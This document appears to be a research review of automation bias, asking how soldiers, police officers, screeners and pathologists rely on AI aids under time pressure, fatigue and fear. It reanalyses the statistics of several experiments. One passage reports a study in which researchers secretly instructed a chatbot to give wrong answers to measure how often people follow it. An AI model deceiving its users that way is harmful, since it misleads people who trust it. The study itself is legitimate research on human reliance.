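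Holbrook and colleagues' results should be compared on a narrower measure, how often people gave up a right answer when wrong advice contradicted it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures self-reliance as the reverse, how often people keep a correct answer when the AI's is incorrect. The West Point paper gives no such figure, but it can be estimated roughly by assuming that first answers were as accurate as in practice, when cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%.

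| Trials counted | Cadets who followed wrong advice | Civilians who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds with wrong advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right answer, rough estimate | 10% | 35% |

The students in the first robot experiment gave up about 53% of their right answers. On this estimate, the civilians were closer to those students than the published 9.0% suggests, but the cadets were still much harder to mislead.

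Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But these percentages almost certainly include trials in which correct advice agreed with the participant's first answer.

The 45.1% for civilians is 718 of 1,592 trials. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so it can have been correct in only about 800 of the 1,592. If civilians had truly rejected correct advice 718 times, their first answers would have been wrong in about nine of every ten trials with correct advice, on a task where guessing is right half the time. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only the cases in which the AI contradicted the respondent, but their counts don't fit that description. The percentages for civilians and cadets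 are so similar mainly because the AI was right about half the time for both groups, so they aren't evidence that cadets reject good advice as often as civilians do.

The paper's overall switching rates are also inconsistent. The text gives 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, while the tables give 14% and 23%. In both, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians, so the difference between the groups is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

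It is less clear why the cadets did better. Their military education may have helped, but they were also much better at the practice task. A difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the test.

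Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' responses to descriptions of the aid as further evidence of calibrated trust. Cadets switched their answers after 8.5% of opinions from an aid described as extensively tested, but after only 4.6% from one described as still in testing. Civilians switched about equally often in both cases. The cadets' response was sensible, but both aids were right about half the time. A false claim about testing would presumably have influenced the cadets too. They also followed human analysts about as often as AI, so their resistance may come more from confidence in their own answers than from an understanding of machines.

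### Labels on a video

The Australian experiment by Dobos and colleagues was closer to a real decision to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe it more fully in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. In August and September 2024, 81 officer trainees played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled weapon, which they aimed and fired with a computer mouse. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past the team. The stranger held a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees had orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

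Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software produces. The researchers made some labels right and some wrong, and told the trainees that the labels could be inaccurate. The first 54 trainees watched clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on whether they decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the trainees could see too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

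The trainees did need help with some clips. The researchers' model estimated that, with clear footage and wrong labels, they made the correct decision 94% of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle. When the person held an unusually shaped camera, the figure was only 32%, which means they shot that person about two times out of three. Correct labels should have helped most in the camera clips, but the model showed almost no benefit from them.

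Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the trainees as hesitant to shoot. They write that, with clear footage, trainees were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have fired. That contradicts the camera result. The percentages would fit it if they meant that 96% of the trainees' decisions to hold fire and only 69% of their decisions to shoot were correct, in which case the trainees were too ready to shoot.

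The experiment found no significant effect of the labels, but it could have missed a large one. For the blurred clips of a person with a rifle, the model's estimated rate of correct decisions was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. This 17-percentage-point difference wasn't statistically significant because only 27 trainees watched blurred footage, and each saw just six clips from that series. The difference may well be due to chance, since a wrong label has no obvious reason to help. But the experiment could just as easily have missed a real benefit of the same size from correct labels.

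The results from the larger group are also inconclusive. For the clear footage of the camera, a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that right labels could have produced from about 20% to 50% correct decisions, compared with 32% for wrong labels. The experiment therefore can't rule out that an aid could raise correct decisions from a third to a half, which would save many lives.

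Blurring the footage could have helped show whether the trainees ignored the labels because they preferred to judge by eye or because they distrusted the aid. But so few trainees took part in the second round that the result gives little support to either explanation.

A smaller pilot study also found that some people ignore advice when they can see the target. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) tested how 14 people responded to spoken directions from a human, a robot or a computer voice. The possible targets included drones and armed robots, and participants had up to 20 seconds to respond. The researchers warned them beforehand that the directions might be wrong. The five ordinary students mostly ignored the directions, while the four soldiers and five trainee officers waited for the full command before firing.

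Every group engaged targets correctly at least 93% of the time, so there were few errors to learn from in the pilot. Some soldiers said aloud that they should not shoot a target and then fired anyway, so they had apparently identified it correctly.

### Why the experiments disagree

The main experiments differ on several points at once, which makes it hard to isolate a cause.

| | Holbrook and colleagues | Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | Dobos and colleagues |
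|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence people could use | Memory of a symbol that had disappeared | Features of a partly hidden aircraft | Video of the person and the object |
| Information about the aid | It could make mistakes | It was fully tested or still in testing | The labels could be wrong |
| Participants | Students and online volunteers | The public; West Point cadets | Officer trainees |
| First answer before the advice | Yes | Yes | No |
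| Time limit | None | 7 or 10 seconds | Clips of about 20 seconds |

Visibility is the most likely explanation for much of the difference. People followed the advice most when the evidence had disappeared, and did not clearly respond to it when they could watch the person throughout. Other experiments support this. Soldiers in Kogler's experiment relied more on a friend-or-foe device when they wore darker goggles, and students in Warden and colleagues' experiment caught more of the headset's mistakes when it kept showing a picture of the target.

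A recent study of trust in military AI found that people were less averse to algorithms, and evaluated their recommendations more thoughtfully, when the AI had features that explained its advice, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). An explanation can give the user something to check when the target is hard to see, though a shooter would need time to read it.

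The warnings explain less of the difference between the two experiments. The robot's users followed it even though it had told them it was fallible, so a general admission that an aid makes mistakes is not enough to stop people from deferring to it. The Australian trainees may have taken their warning more seriously because it came from the researchers, during a ten-minute briefing that also covered the limits of target-recognition software. Neither experiment had a group that received no warning, so neither can measure the warnings' effect.

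The West Point comparison suggests that responses also depend on who takes part, since cadets and civilians responded differently to the same test. But the cadets' advantage in practice makes it hard to separate the effect of military training from that of skill at recognising aircraft. An experienced soldier who is hard to mislead about a rifle could still be easily misled about an unfamiliar drone.

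Asking people for a first answer could either increase or reduce their reliance on the machine. They may defend the answer they gave, but a contradictory answer from the machine also gives them a specific reason to doubt it. Asking for a first answer also makes any influence easier to measure, because researchers can see whether each person's answer changes. The Australian researchers could only compare average results for clips with different labels. If right labels had improved a few decisions and wrong labels had worsened a few others, the larger differences between trainees and between clips could easily have hidden the effect.

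The procedure also resembles an analyst's job more than a shooter's. An analyst in a command post may form a view, see the software's recommendation and reconsider. A soldier whose sight displays labels sees the label and the person together, and so has no earlier answer to defend or give up. In that respect, the Australian experiment is the better guide to what a shooter would do.

People in the robot experiments could take as long as they liked to answer, so a lack of time can't explain the high rate of reversals.

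All of these experiments used simulated AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that about a third of the studies it reviewed did too, and cautions that people may behave differently with unrealistic systems than with real ones. Simulation lets researchers control when the advice is wrong, but in these experiments it was wrong far more often than any army would accept from a working device. Participants also had only a dozen or so decisions in which to get used to the advice.

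That may make the reassuring results too optimistic. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A soldier whose display has labelled people correctly for six months may therefore be easier to mislead than the cadets and trainees were.

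## Does time pressure make people rely on machines more?

A deadline could make people rely on an aid more, because they have no time to check its output, or less, because they have no time to read it. Researchers have reported both effects. The increases in reliance are mostly small, and only one of the more recent experiments clearly shows that a deadline made people accept more wrong advice.

### What a deadline cuts short

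Both predictions can be right, because devices differ in how long their output takes to read and to check. Suppose an officer has one second to decide whether to shoot. If she needs 0.3 seconds to take in a coloured frame and 1.5 seconds to see properly what a man is holding, she has time only for the frame and will probably rely on it. If her device is a friend-or-foe query like the one in Kogler's test, which took soldiers 1.9 seconds, the answer comes too late and she has to rely on a hurried look. With five seconds, she could use either device and still check it.

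Checking also takes longer for some messages than for others. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had volunteers search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. Correct responses took an average of 2.8 seconds when there was a weapon and 5.3 seconds when there was none. A searcher can stop after finding a weapon but has to look everywhere to be sure there isn't one.

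A soldier can check an "armed" label by looking at one man's hands, but has to search the whole scene to check a display that shows no alerts. A deadline should therefore interfere more with checking an all-clear than with checking an alert. If so, hurry would increase omission errors more than commission errors.

### Experiments that found more reliance

Rieger and colleagues report that, in several studies from 2008 onwards, Rice and colleagues found that extreme time pressure made people follow an automated aid more. The aids were highly reliable, so following them could make up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying. Rieger and colleagues don't give the deadlines, but they describe the pressure as much stronger than in their own experiment, where people had at least five seconds. They suggest that the pressure may have forced people to depend on the aid.

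Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People answered, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and could then change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

People changed 17.7% of their answers after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view. This difference doesn't show that time pressure made them more deferential. The published averages imply that their first answers were right 63% of the time after 2 seconds and 68% after 10, so the shorter view left more wrong answers for the system to contradict. A rough calculation suggests that people switched to the system's answer in about half of the disagreements after either view. Hua and colleagues also point out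 that people had more opportunities to change their answers under time pressure.

It is unclear from the experiment whether time pressure makes people accept more of a system's mistakes. When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell between their first and final answers, by 44% of its starting value after a 2-second view, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10. People may therefore over-rely on the system more under pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each person saw only two wrong answers from the system at each viewing time. In an earlier version of the experiment, with photographs that people found easier to match, the results followed the expected pattern but no effects were significant.

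Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 pathology professionals estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with estimates from a real AI program, which was highly accurate on only about half of the images. In both sessions, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same experiment further, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

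To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues compared each expert's first estimate (I), the AI's estimate (A) and the expert's final estimate (F):

weight given to the AI = |F − I| ÷ (|F − A| + |F − I|)

An expert who first says 20%, sees that the AI estimated 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. In the 2026 analysis, the average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

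Time pressure did not increase the number of harmful changes. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert started on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for a DNA test, and then moved to the wrong side in line with the AI. There were 19 such cases among 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 among 280 without it, or about 7% each. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but 19 cases per condition are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

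Even the higher weight may not be entirely due to reliance, because the formula counts any change from the first estimate, whatever the reason. An expert who said 20%, ignored the AI's 40%, and said 25% two weeks later would still get a weight of 0.25. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, which could by itself raise the weight. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the AI, which would have shown how much estimates change anyway.

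### Experiments that found no increase

In the luggage experiment, 45 people had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. For half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time displayed its verdict just before the image appeared, then put a red or green frame around the image. People saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then had to uncover it piece by piece with a mouse. This let Rieger and colleagues measure how much of each bag people searched.

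The shorter deadline reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, but it did not change the aid's effect on any measure. People relied on the aid somewhat at both deadlines. When a bag contained no weapon, they searched less of it if they had the aid. Overall, they were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

Rieger and colleagues think people had little reason to rely on the aid, because the task was fairly easy and they did better without help. That explanation fits the 10-second group better than the 5-second group. With 10 seconds, people's sensitivity averaged 2.81, above the aid's 2.59, but with 5 seconds it averaged 1.96. The 5-second group could have improved by relying on the aid more, but they didn't do so.

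Bags left unanswered when time ran out counted as "no weapon", which also affected the errors. The shorter deadline lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points for bags with a weapon but by only 4.0 for bags without one. Similarly, an officer who runs out of time has held fire by default, whatever label the display shows.

Rosbach and colleagues cite another experiment, by Rieger and Manzey (2022), as evidence that people rely on aids less when time is short. They do not describe the task, the deadline or the aid's reliability, so readers can learn little from their account about when reliance is likely to decrease.

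Press accounts credit a University of Pennsylvania experiment with a much stronger effect, which its results do not show. In the Stanford Daily opinion piece *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) writes that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI. The experiment is the second of three in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026).

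Shaw and Nave gave 485 people reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some of the puzzles incorrectly. Those who consulted it followed its wrong advice 74.6% of the time without a time limit and slightly less often, 72.3% of the time, with a 30-second limit. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that reliance "remained strong", which roughly matches these results.

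The time limit seems to have made people worse at the puzzles in general, but not more inclined to trust the chatbot. On a puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell by between eight and nine percentage points both when the chatbot was right (from 80.0% to 71.3%) and when it was wrong (from 20.4% to 12.1%).

There are also slight signs that people had too little time to use the chatbot. They opened it for 49.9% of puzzles with the limit and 53.9% without, and they followed its correct advice 67.4% of the time with the limit and 80.3% without. Typing a question and reading the reply can take up much of the 30 seconds. But the limit's effect on following correct advice did not differ significantly from its effect on following wrong advice, and some people may have accepted the correct answer but run out of time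 to enter it.

### Advice before or after one's own look

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the order of advice and judgement matters. Participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 70%. Some participants saw the recommendation from the start, while others saw it only after giving their own answer. A timer showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien, but participants could go over it.

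In the first experiment, each of 159 people worked both with and without the timer. Those who saw the advice first followed 51% of wrong or second-best recommendations without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that was not significant. People who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave the timer to only some of the 316 people in a second experiment, where it significantly increased over-reliance among those who saw the advice first. With the timer, they also over-relied more than people who had to answer before seeing the advice, but without it the two groups did not differ significantly.

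Swaroop and colleagues explain this by anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer available and adjust it too little. Adjusting takes time, so a hurried person who sees the machine's answer first stays closer to it. Hurry could instead make people stick to their own view if they have already answered. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues on advice given after a person has answered, in which time pressure sometimes raised reliance and sometimes lowered it, depending on the task and when the pressure began.

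In the second experiment, people under time pressure who saw the AI's recommendation first were faster than those who saw it second, and about as accurate. They repeated more of the AI's mistakes but presumably made fewer of their own.

| Task | Tighter limit compared with | Aid's accuracy | When the advice came | Effect of the tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage X-rays | 5 s with 10 s | 85% | Before the search | No detectable change in reliance |
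| Pairs of faces | 2 s with 10 s of viewing | 92.3% | After a first answer | More changed answers (17.7%, up from 14.8%) |
| Tumour cells | 10 s with no limit | High on about half of the images | Two weeks after a first answer | More weight on the AI (0.54, up from 0.48), but no more harmful changes |
| Medicines for aliens, second experiment | Suggested 60 s with no timer | 70% | Before or after a first answer | More over-reliance when the advice came first |
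| Reasoning puzzles | 30 s with no limit | Wrong on some puzzles by design | When people asked for it | Wrong advice followed about equally often (72.3% and 74.6%) |

The order in which people saw the advice can't explain all of these results. When hurried, the luggage screeners, who saw the advice first, did not rely on it more, while the people matching faces, who saw it second, changed more answers. Much of that difference is probably due to how well people do alone. Even with five seconds, the luggage screeners had about the same share of correct answers as their aid. The people matching faces did far worse than theirs, and they could not check its answer against the photographs, which had already disappeared.

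### When relying more is right

Relying on an aid more under a deadline isn't necessarily automation bias, because the deadline also makes people less accurate on their own. Suppose that an aid tells an officer whether people are armed, and is right 90% of the time. The officer alone is right 85% of the time, but only 65% of the time under a deadline. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. In 200 encounters, they would disagree as follows:

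| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 44 | 76 |
| Aid is right | 27 | 63 |
| Officer is right | 17 | 13 |
| Share in which the aid is right | 61% | 83% |

When the officer and the aid disagree, the aid is right 61% of the time without a deadline and 83% of the time under one. Without a deadline, she therefore has good reason to look again before deferring to the aid. Under the deadline, she should defer if she can't look again and a wrong shot is as bad as a missed threat. An officer who always deferred would change 44 answers without the deadline and 76 under it. Deferring under the deadline raises her accuracy from 65% to 90%, though someone counting only changed answers might call the increase automation bias.

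The deadline still lowers her accuracy. With time for a second look, she might accept 24 of the aid's 27 corrections and stand by her own answer in 13 of the 17 cases where she was right and the aid was wrong. She would then judge 190 of the 200 people correctly, or 95%. If she follows the aid without looking again, she misjudges 20 people, including 13 she would have judged correctly with a second look.

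The people matching faces were in a similar position, but they relied on their aid too little. After seeing the faces for 2 seconds and getting the system's advice, they were right 78% of the time. They would have been right 92% of the time if they had always followed it. Relying on the system more under a deadline moved them closer to the best available strategy.

The aid may fall below the 90% reliability assumed in the officer's example when she has to hurry in a real shooting. Software may need only a fraction of a second to produce an answer, but if a man steps out from behind a car for half a second, the camera can record him for only that long. If that reduced the aid's reliability to 60%, the officer would do better to rely on her own judgment, which is right 65% of the time.

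The other assumption is that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which also obscures how much the two labels differ in reliability. Suppose one person in 20 is armed and the aid correctly labels 90% of armed people and 90% of unarmed people. Its "unarmed" label would be right more than 99% of the time, but its "armed" label only about a third of the time, because there are so many more unarmed people to mislabel. An officer with no time to check would therefore have good reason to accept an "unarmed" label, but not to fire on the basis of an "armed" one.

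### From seconds to a fraction of a second

Most of these experiments gave people between 2 and 60 seconds. In the exchanges that Blair and colleagues timed, officers fired an average of 380 milliseconds after the suspect moved. That is too little time to look at a hand, read a label and weigh one against the other. The experiments are a better guide to the seconds before a suspect moves, or to a guard watching someone walk towards a gate. Screening luggage in a hurry also doesn't involve stopping a trigger pull that has already begun.

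In the last half second before a shot, a label can affect the decision mainly if the officer has already read it. The most relevant experiments are therefore those in which people received the advice first. Any effect would probably come through expectation, so an officer who has read "armed" may need less evidence before she fires when the man's hand moves. But these experiments conflict. Time pressure increased over-reliance in the second alien experiment and had no detectable effect on reliance in the luggage experiment.

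*The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability* (Liechty, 2019) used much shorter times. Sixty people searched X-ray images of bags for a knife, seeing each image for between 250 milliseconds and 3 seconds. One aid marked an area of the bag, and another advised them to stop the bag or let it pass. Both aids improved sensitivity when they were 90% reliable, and marking an area helped more, but the benefit disappeared when they were 60% reliable.

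Liechty also measured how quickly people's accuracy rose with viewing time and the level at which it stopped rising. The marked area raised that level but didn't help people reach it sooner. If a box on a soldier's display works the same way, it could help her judge better when she has time to look, without helping her recognise a gun any faster. Liechty limited how long people saw the image but not how long they took to answer, so they had time to think that a shooter may not have.

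People can also do little better than guessing when they see something only briefly. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people matched faces correctly about 60% of the time after seeing them for 0.2 seconds, where guessing would have given about 50%, and nearly 90% of the time after 2 seconds. If a glimpse of a man's hand is equally uninformative, even an aid that is right only 75% of the time could be more accurate than the officer. But she could use its answer only if it reached her before she had to fire, and if the man hadn't since put down a gun or picked one up.

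## What do fatigue and fear do to shooters and their use of aids?

The few experiments on sleepy people using aids don't support the idea that tired people rely on machines more, even though checking takes effort. In one of them, the sleepy people checked more carefully than the rested ones.

Fatigue can come from sleep loss or from long effort at a demanding task. The second kind, mental fatigue, can develop within an hour of a soldier getting up from a full night's sleep. Acute fear is a short-lived response to danger. In practice these states overlap. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a review, describes an experiment in which people who had missed a night's sleep found a low-stress task more stressful than rested people did. An officer at the end of a night shift may therefore be more frightened, as well as sleepier, than a rested colleague in the same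 situation.

### Mental fatigue

Head, Tenan and colleagues (2017), in *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, had 20 infantry soldiers fire live rounds at silhouettes that popped up for 0.6 seconds, 25 to 100 metres away. White lines on each silhouette formed a T if the soldier should shoot and a slanted shape if he should not. Four in five had the T. Before shooting on one day, the soldiers spent 49 minutes on a digit test like the one Wilson and colleagues used, pressing a button for every digit except 3. On another day, they watched a 49-minute documentary about trains instead.

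| | After the digit test | After the documentary |
|---|---|---|
| No-shoot silhouettes fired at | 48% | 32% |
| Shoot silhouettes not fired at | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| Hit rate | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| Average time to fire | 792 ms | 795 ms |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. The averages imply that sensitivity, d′, fell from about 2.0 to 1.5, while the criterion, c, moved from about −0.5 to −0.7. The soldiers aimed as well as before and fired no faster, but they more often fired when they should have held their fire.

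They used the same red-dot sight on both days, so the study did not test an aiming aid. But it suggests that such an aid can only help a mentally tired soldier so much. If fatigue harms the decision to shoot but not the aim, a better sight would mostly improve the aim and do little for the decision.

Fatigue may be only part of the explanation. The digit test and the shooting task both encourage a habit of responding, but a documentary about trains does not. Head and colleagues think the effect was unusually large because both tasks required holding back a response. Soldiers tired by 49 minutes of map reading might have made fewer wrong shots.

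Soldiers more typically become mentally tired from long guard duty. Head and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent three hours on simulated sentry duty, telling friends from foes. As time went on, those who had taken caffeine made fewer errors than those who had taken a placebo.

### Sleep loss

Too little sleep can make people more inclined to shoot without making them worse at seeing who is armed. In *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot*, Scullin, Hebl and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 40 young adults to normal or late bedtimes for four nights, and the groups slept an average of 7.7 and 6.2 hours a night, respectively. Participants then did a computer shoot/don't-shoot task with pictures of Black and White men, some of whom held guns.

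The two groups had similar sensitivity, but the average criterion was −0.03 after normal sleep and −0.16 after short nights. For a shooter with a d′ of 2, this small change would mean firing at about 20 unarmed people in 100 instead of 16 or 17. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Most of the shift was in decisions about White men, because well-rested participants were more cautious about shooting White men but not Black men.

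A whole night without sleep seems to have a different effect. In *Sleep Deprivation and Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, people who had been awake for 24 hours made more errors than rested people and shot more unarmed targets. The researchers used a diffusion model, which assumes that a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then acts. They found that sleepless people took in less information from the pictures, and that caffeine lowered the threshold, making people less cautious. So coffee might keep a sentry attentive through a dull night but also make her quicker to decide.

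Soldiers need different help with these two effects. An accurate identification aid could supply some of the information that a sleepless soldier misses. A soldier who sees well enough but has become too ready to fire needs a reason to wait. A correct "unarmed" label might give her one, but a target cue would not.

The evidence on police is mixed. Ma, Correll and colleagues (2013) argue in *When Fatigue Turns Deadly* that fatigue increases racial bias in shooting decisions. Their evidence is an experiment with undergraduates and a correlational study of police recruits. According to Scullin and colleagues, recruits who reported sleeping about five and a quarter hours or less showed more bias in the shooting task than those who reported about eight or more. Recruits who sleep less may also differ from the others in many other ways, and none of the recruits had yet spent years on night shifts.

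Experienced patrol officers also went through deadly-force simulations twice, once right after the last of five consecutive 10-hour-40-minute shifts and once after 72 hours off. Fatigue did not significantly affect their shooting, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Their experience may have protected them, or a run of long shifts may be less harmful than a night without sleep. However, Scullin and colleagues mention other simulator research in which night-shift officers were less likely than day-shift officers to prevent a deadly outcome.

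### Fear

Frightened officers shoot less accurately. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) found this in *Training with anxiety*, a study of 27 officers whose opponent fired back with coloured soap cartridges. Fear's effect on judgement matters more than its effect on accuracy when a shooter must decide whether someone is holding a phone or a pistol.

*Shoot or Don't Shoot? Why Police Officers Are More Inclined to Shoot When They Are Anxious* (Nieuwenhuys et al., 2012) reports that anxious officers also responded faster when a suspect had a gun. Their gaze did not seem to change. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues conclude that anxious officers acted more on expectations of threat and less on what they could see.

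If that is right, an "armed" label could especially influence a frightened officer, and she might shoot a man while looking directly at the phone in his hand. An aid that draws her eyes to his hands would not solve the problem, since she is already looking there. This is speculation, because the officers had no aid.

*Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012) also separates perception from action. Officers underestimated the distance to an approaching suspect no more under high threat than under low threat, but they shot him earlier when the threat was high. A laser rangefinder would correct their distance estimates but might not delay the shot, because fear changed how close they were willing to let him come.

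Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, tried to frighten 79 male soldiers with electric shocks. In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked towards each soldier, who had to shoot enemies and let friends pass. In one session, a belt shocked his torso after every error, and in the other it only vibrated.

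Under the threat of a shock, soldiers decided slightly sooner, when the figure was about 5% farther away. They were also less confident in their decisions, with an average rating of 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.8 without the threat. But they were no worse at telling friends from enemies. Their d′ was 1.4 with the threat and 1.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their criterion did not change significantly either.

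That is weak evidence that soldiers judge well when afraid, because these soldiers' average anxiety stayed in the "no or low" range after both sessions. Their heart rate during the shooting task did differ, at about 90 beats a minute with the shocks and 83 without. Each soldier also judged only 15 figures per session. The evidence that they decided sooner is also weak, because when Cantelon and colleagues analysed the clear and blended camouflage patterns separately, the threat had no overall effect on decision distance.

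Cantelon and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people who expected a shock for their errors did become readier to shoot, and shot more friendly targets. In other experiments, where shocks came unpredictably, people got better at holding back a response. Fear can therefore make someone more careful or readier to shoot, and it isn't clear which to expect in a real encounter. Other parts of an encounter can go wrong too. *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers' actions* (Renden, Landman and colleagues, 2017) found that more anxious officers communicated worse and used force less proportionately in a simulated arrest.

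### Do sleepy people check an aid less?

The best test of whether sleepy people check an automated aid less comes from Berlin, where 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an alarm sounded and the aid gave a diagnosis. Before ordering a repair, students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, valves and graphs to see the readings for ten seconds each. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it.

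Each student worked one session in the daytime and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly over the two sessions, then got one wrong. Half the students encountered this error during the day and half at night.

The students checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly at night, when they were sleepy. They looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and took 22.7 seconds before ordering a repair, compared with 19.6. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, seven of the 16 students who received it by day followed it, but only one of the 16 who received it at night did. The groups were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a difference that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

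The clicks also suggest that incomplete checking contributed heavily to the commission errors in Berlin. The daytime students who caught the mistake had looked at every reading they needed, while those who followed the aid had looked at an average of 62%. Skitka's flight experiment couldn't show whether people failed to look at the gauges or looked and overruled them.

The researchers suggest that the tired students checked more because they knew they were impaired and compensated by taking more care, or because checking helped them stay awake. The extra care had drawbacks. Students rated the night session as more effortful and responded more slowly to a second task, clicking on an icon whenever it appeared. Similarly, a tired soldier who carefully verifies the label on one man might be slower to notice another man in a doorway.

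Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 military sonar operators, whose job is to find threats. The operators searched images of the seabed in four sessions during about 24 hours awake. In three sessions, including both late ones, software drew dashed circles around possible targets, and the operators had to accept or reject each circle.

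| | Daytime | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cues accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct cues rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Trust in the software (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Confidence in their own false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Time to finish | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |

Smith and colleagues say tiredness did not change how often the operators accepted false cues, but their analysis can't establish that. The data on false cues fitted "some change" and "no change" almost equally well. For the rejection of correct cues, the data favoured "no change" by nearly ten to one.

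The late sessions always came last, so practice could have hidden some effects of fatigue. Practice might also explain why the operators finished faster, though they may have hurried because they wanted to go to bed. Repeatedly seeing the software make mistakes could also have lowered their trust, whether or not they were tired.

The rise in confidence is more worrying because the operators became surer of their false alarms but not of their correct detections. Their confidence therefore became a poorer guide to whether they were right. A shooter who feels sure that a man the aid has marked is an enemy has little reason to check again.

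Neither experiment supports the idea that people rely more on machines when they are sleepy, and the Berlin experiment contradicts it. But people in both had time to be careful. The Berlin students took about 20 seconds over each fault, and the sonar operators had up to three hours per session. A tired officer with no time for extra checks might still rely on a label more than a rested officer would.

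People also need to know they are impaired before they can compensate for it. Of the 20 people whose sleep Scullin and colleagues restricted, eight believed they had adapted to it, and people who believed this were still readier to shoot. A soldier who has got used to short nights may see no need for extra checks. Ferguson, in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, describes an experiment suggesting that sleep-deprived people struggle to adapt when something unexpected happens. An aid failing after months of working well would be unexpected in this way, although the sleepy students in Berlin coped well when their aid failed.

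The Berlin students and the sonar operators had been awake for a long time, but their results don't show how mental fatigue from hours of watching a display full of boxes affects the use of aids. A soldier who has already checked 200 correct labels that day may be less willing to check the next one. The Berlin students who followed the wrong diagnosis during the day had checked less and less as the session went on, which is consistent with this.

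### What an aid can make up for

An aid can offset much of the harm of sleep loss. With an aid, the Berlin students identified more than 98% of faults, by day and by night, compared with 92% to 96% without one. Half of them had an aid that only named the fault, and the other half had one that also made the repair once they approved it. Students with the second aid found faults as quickly at night as by day. Those with the simpler aid were slower at night at first, then improved.

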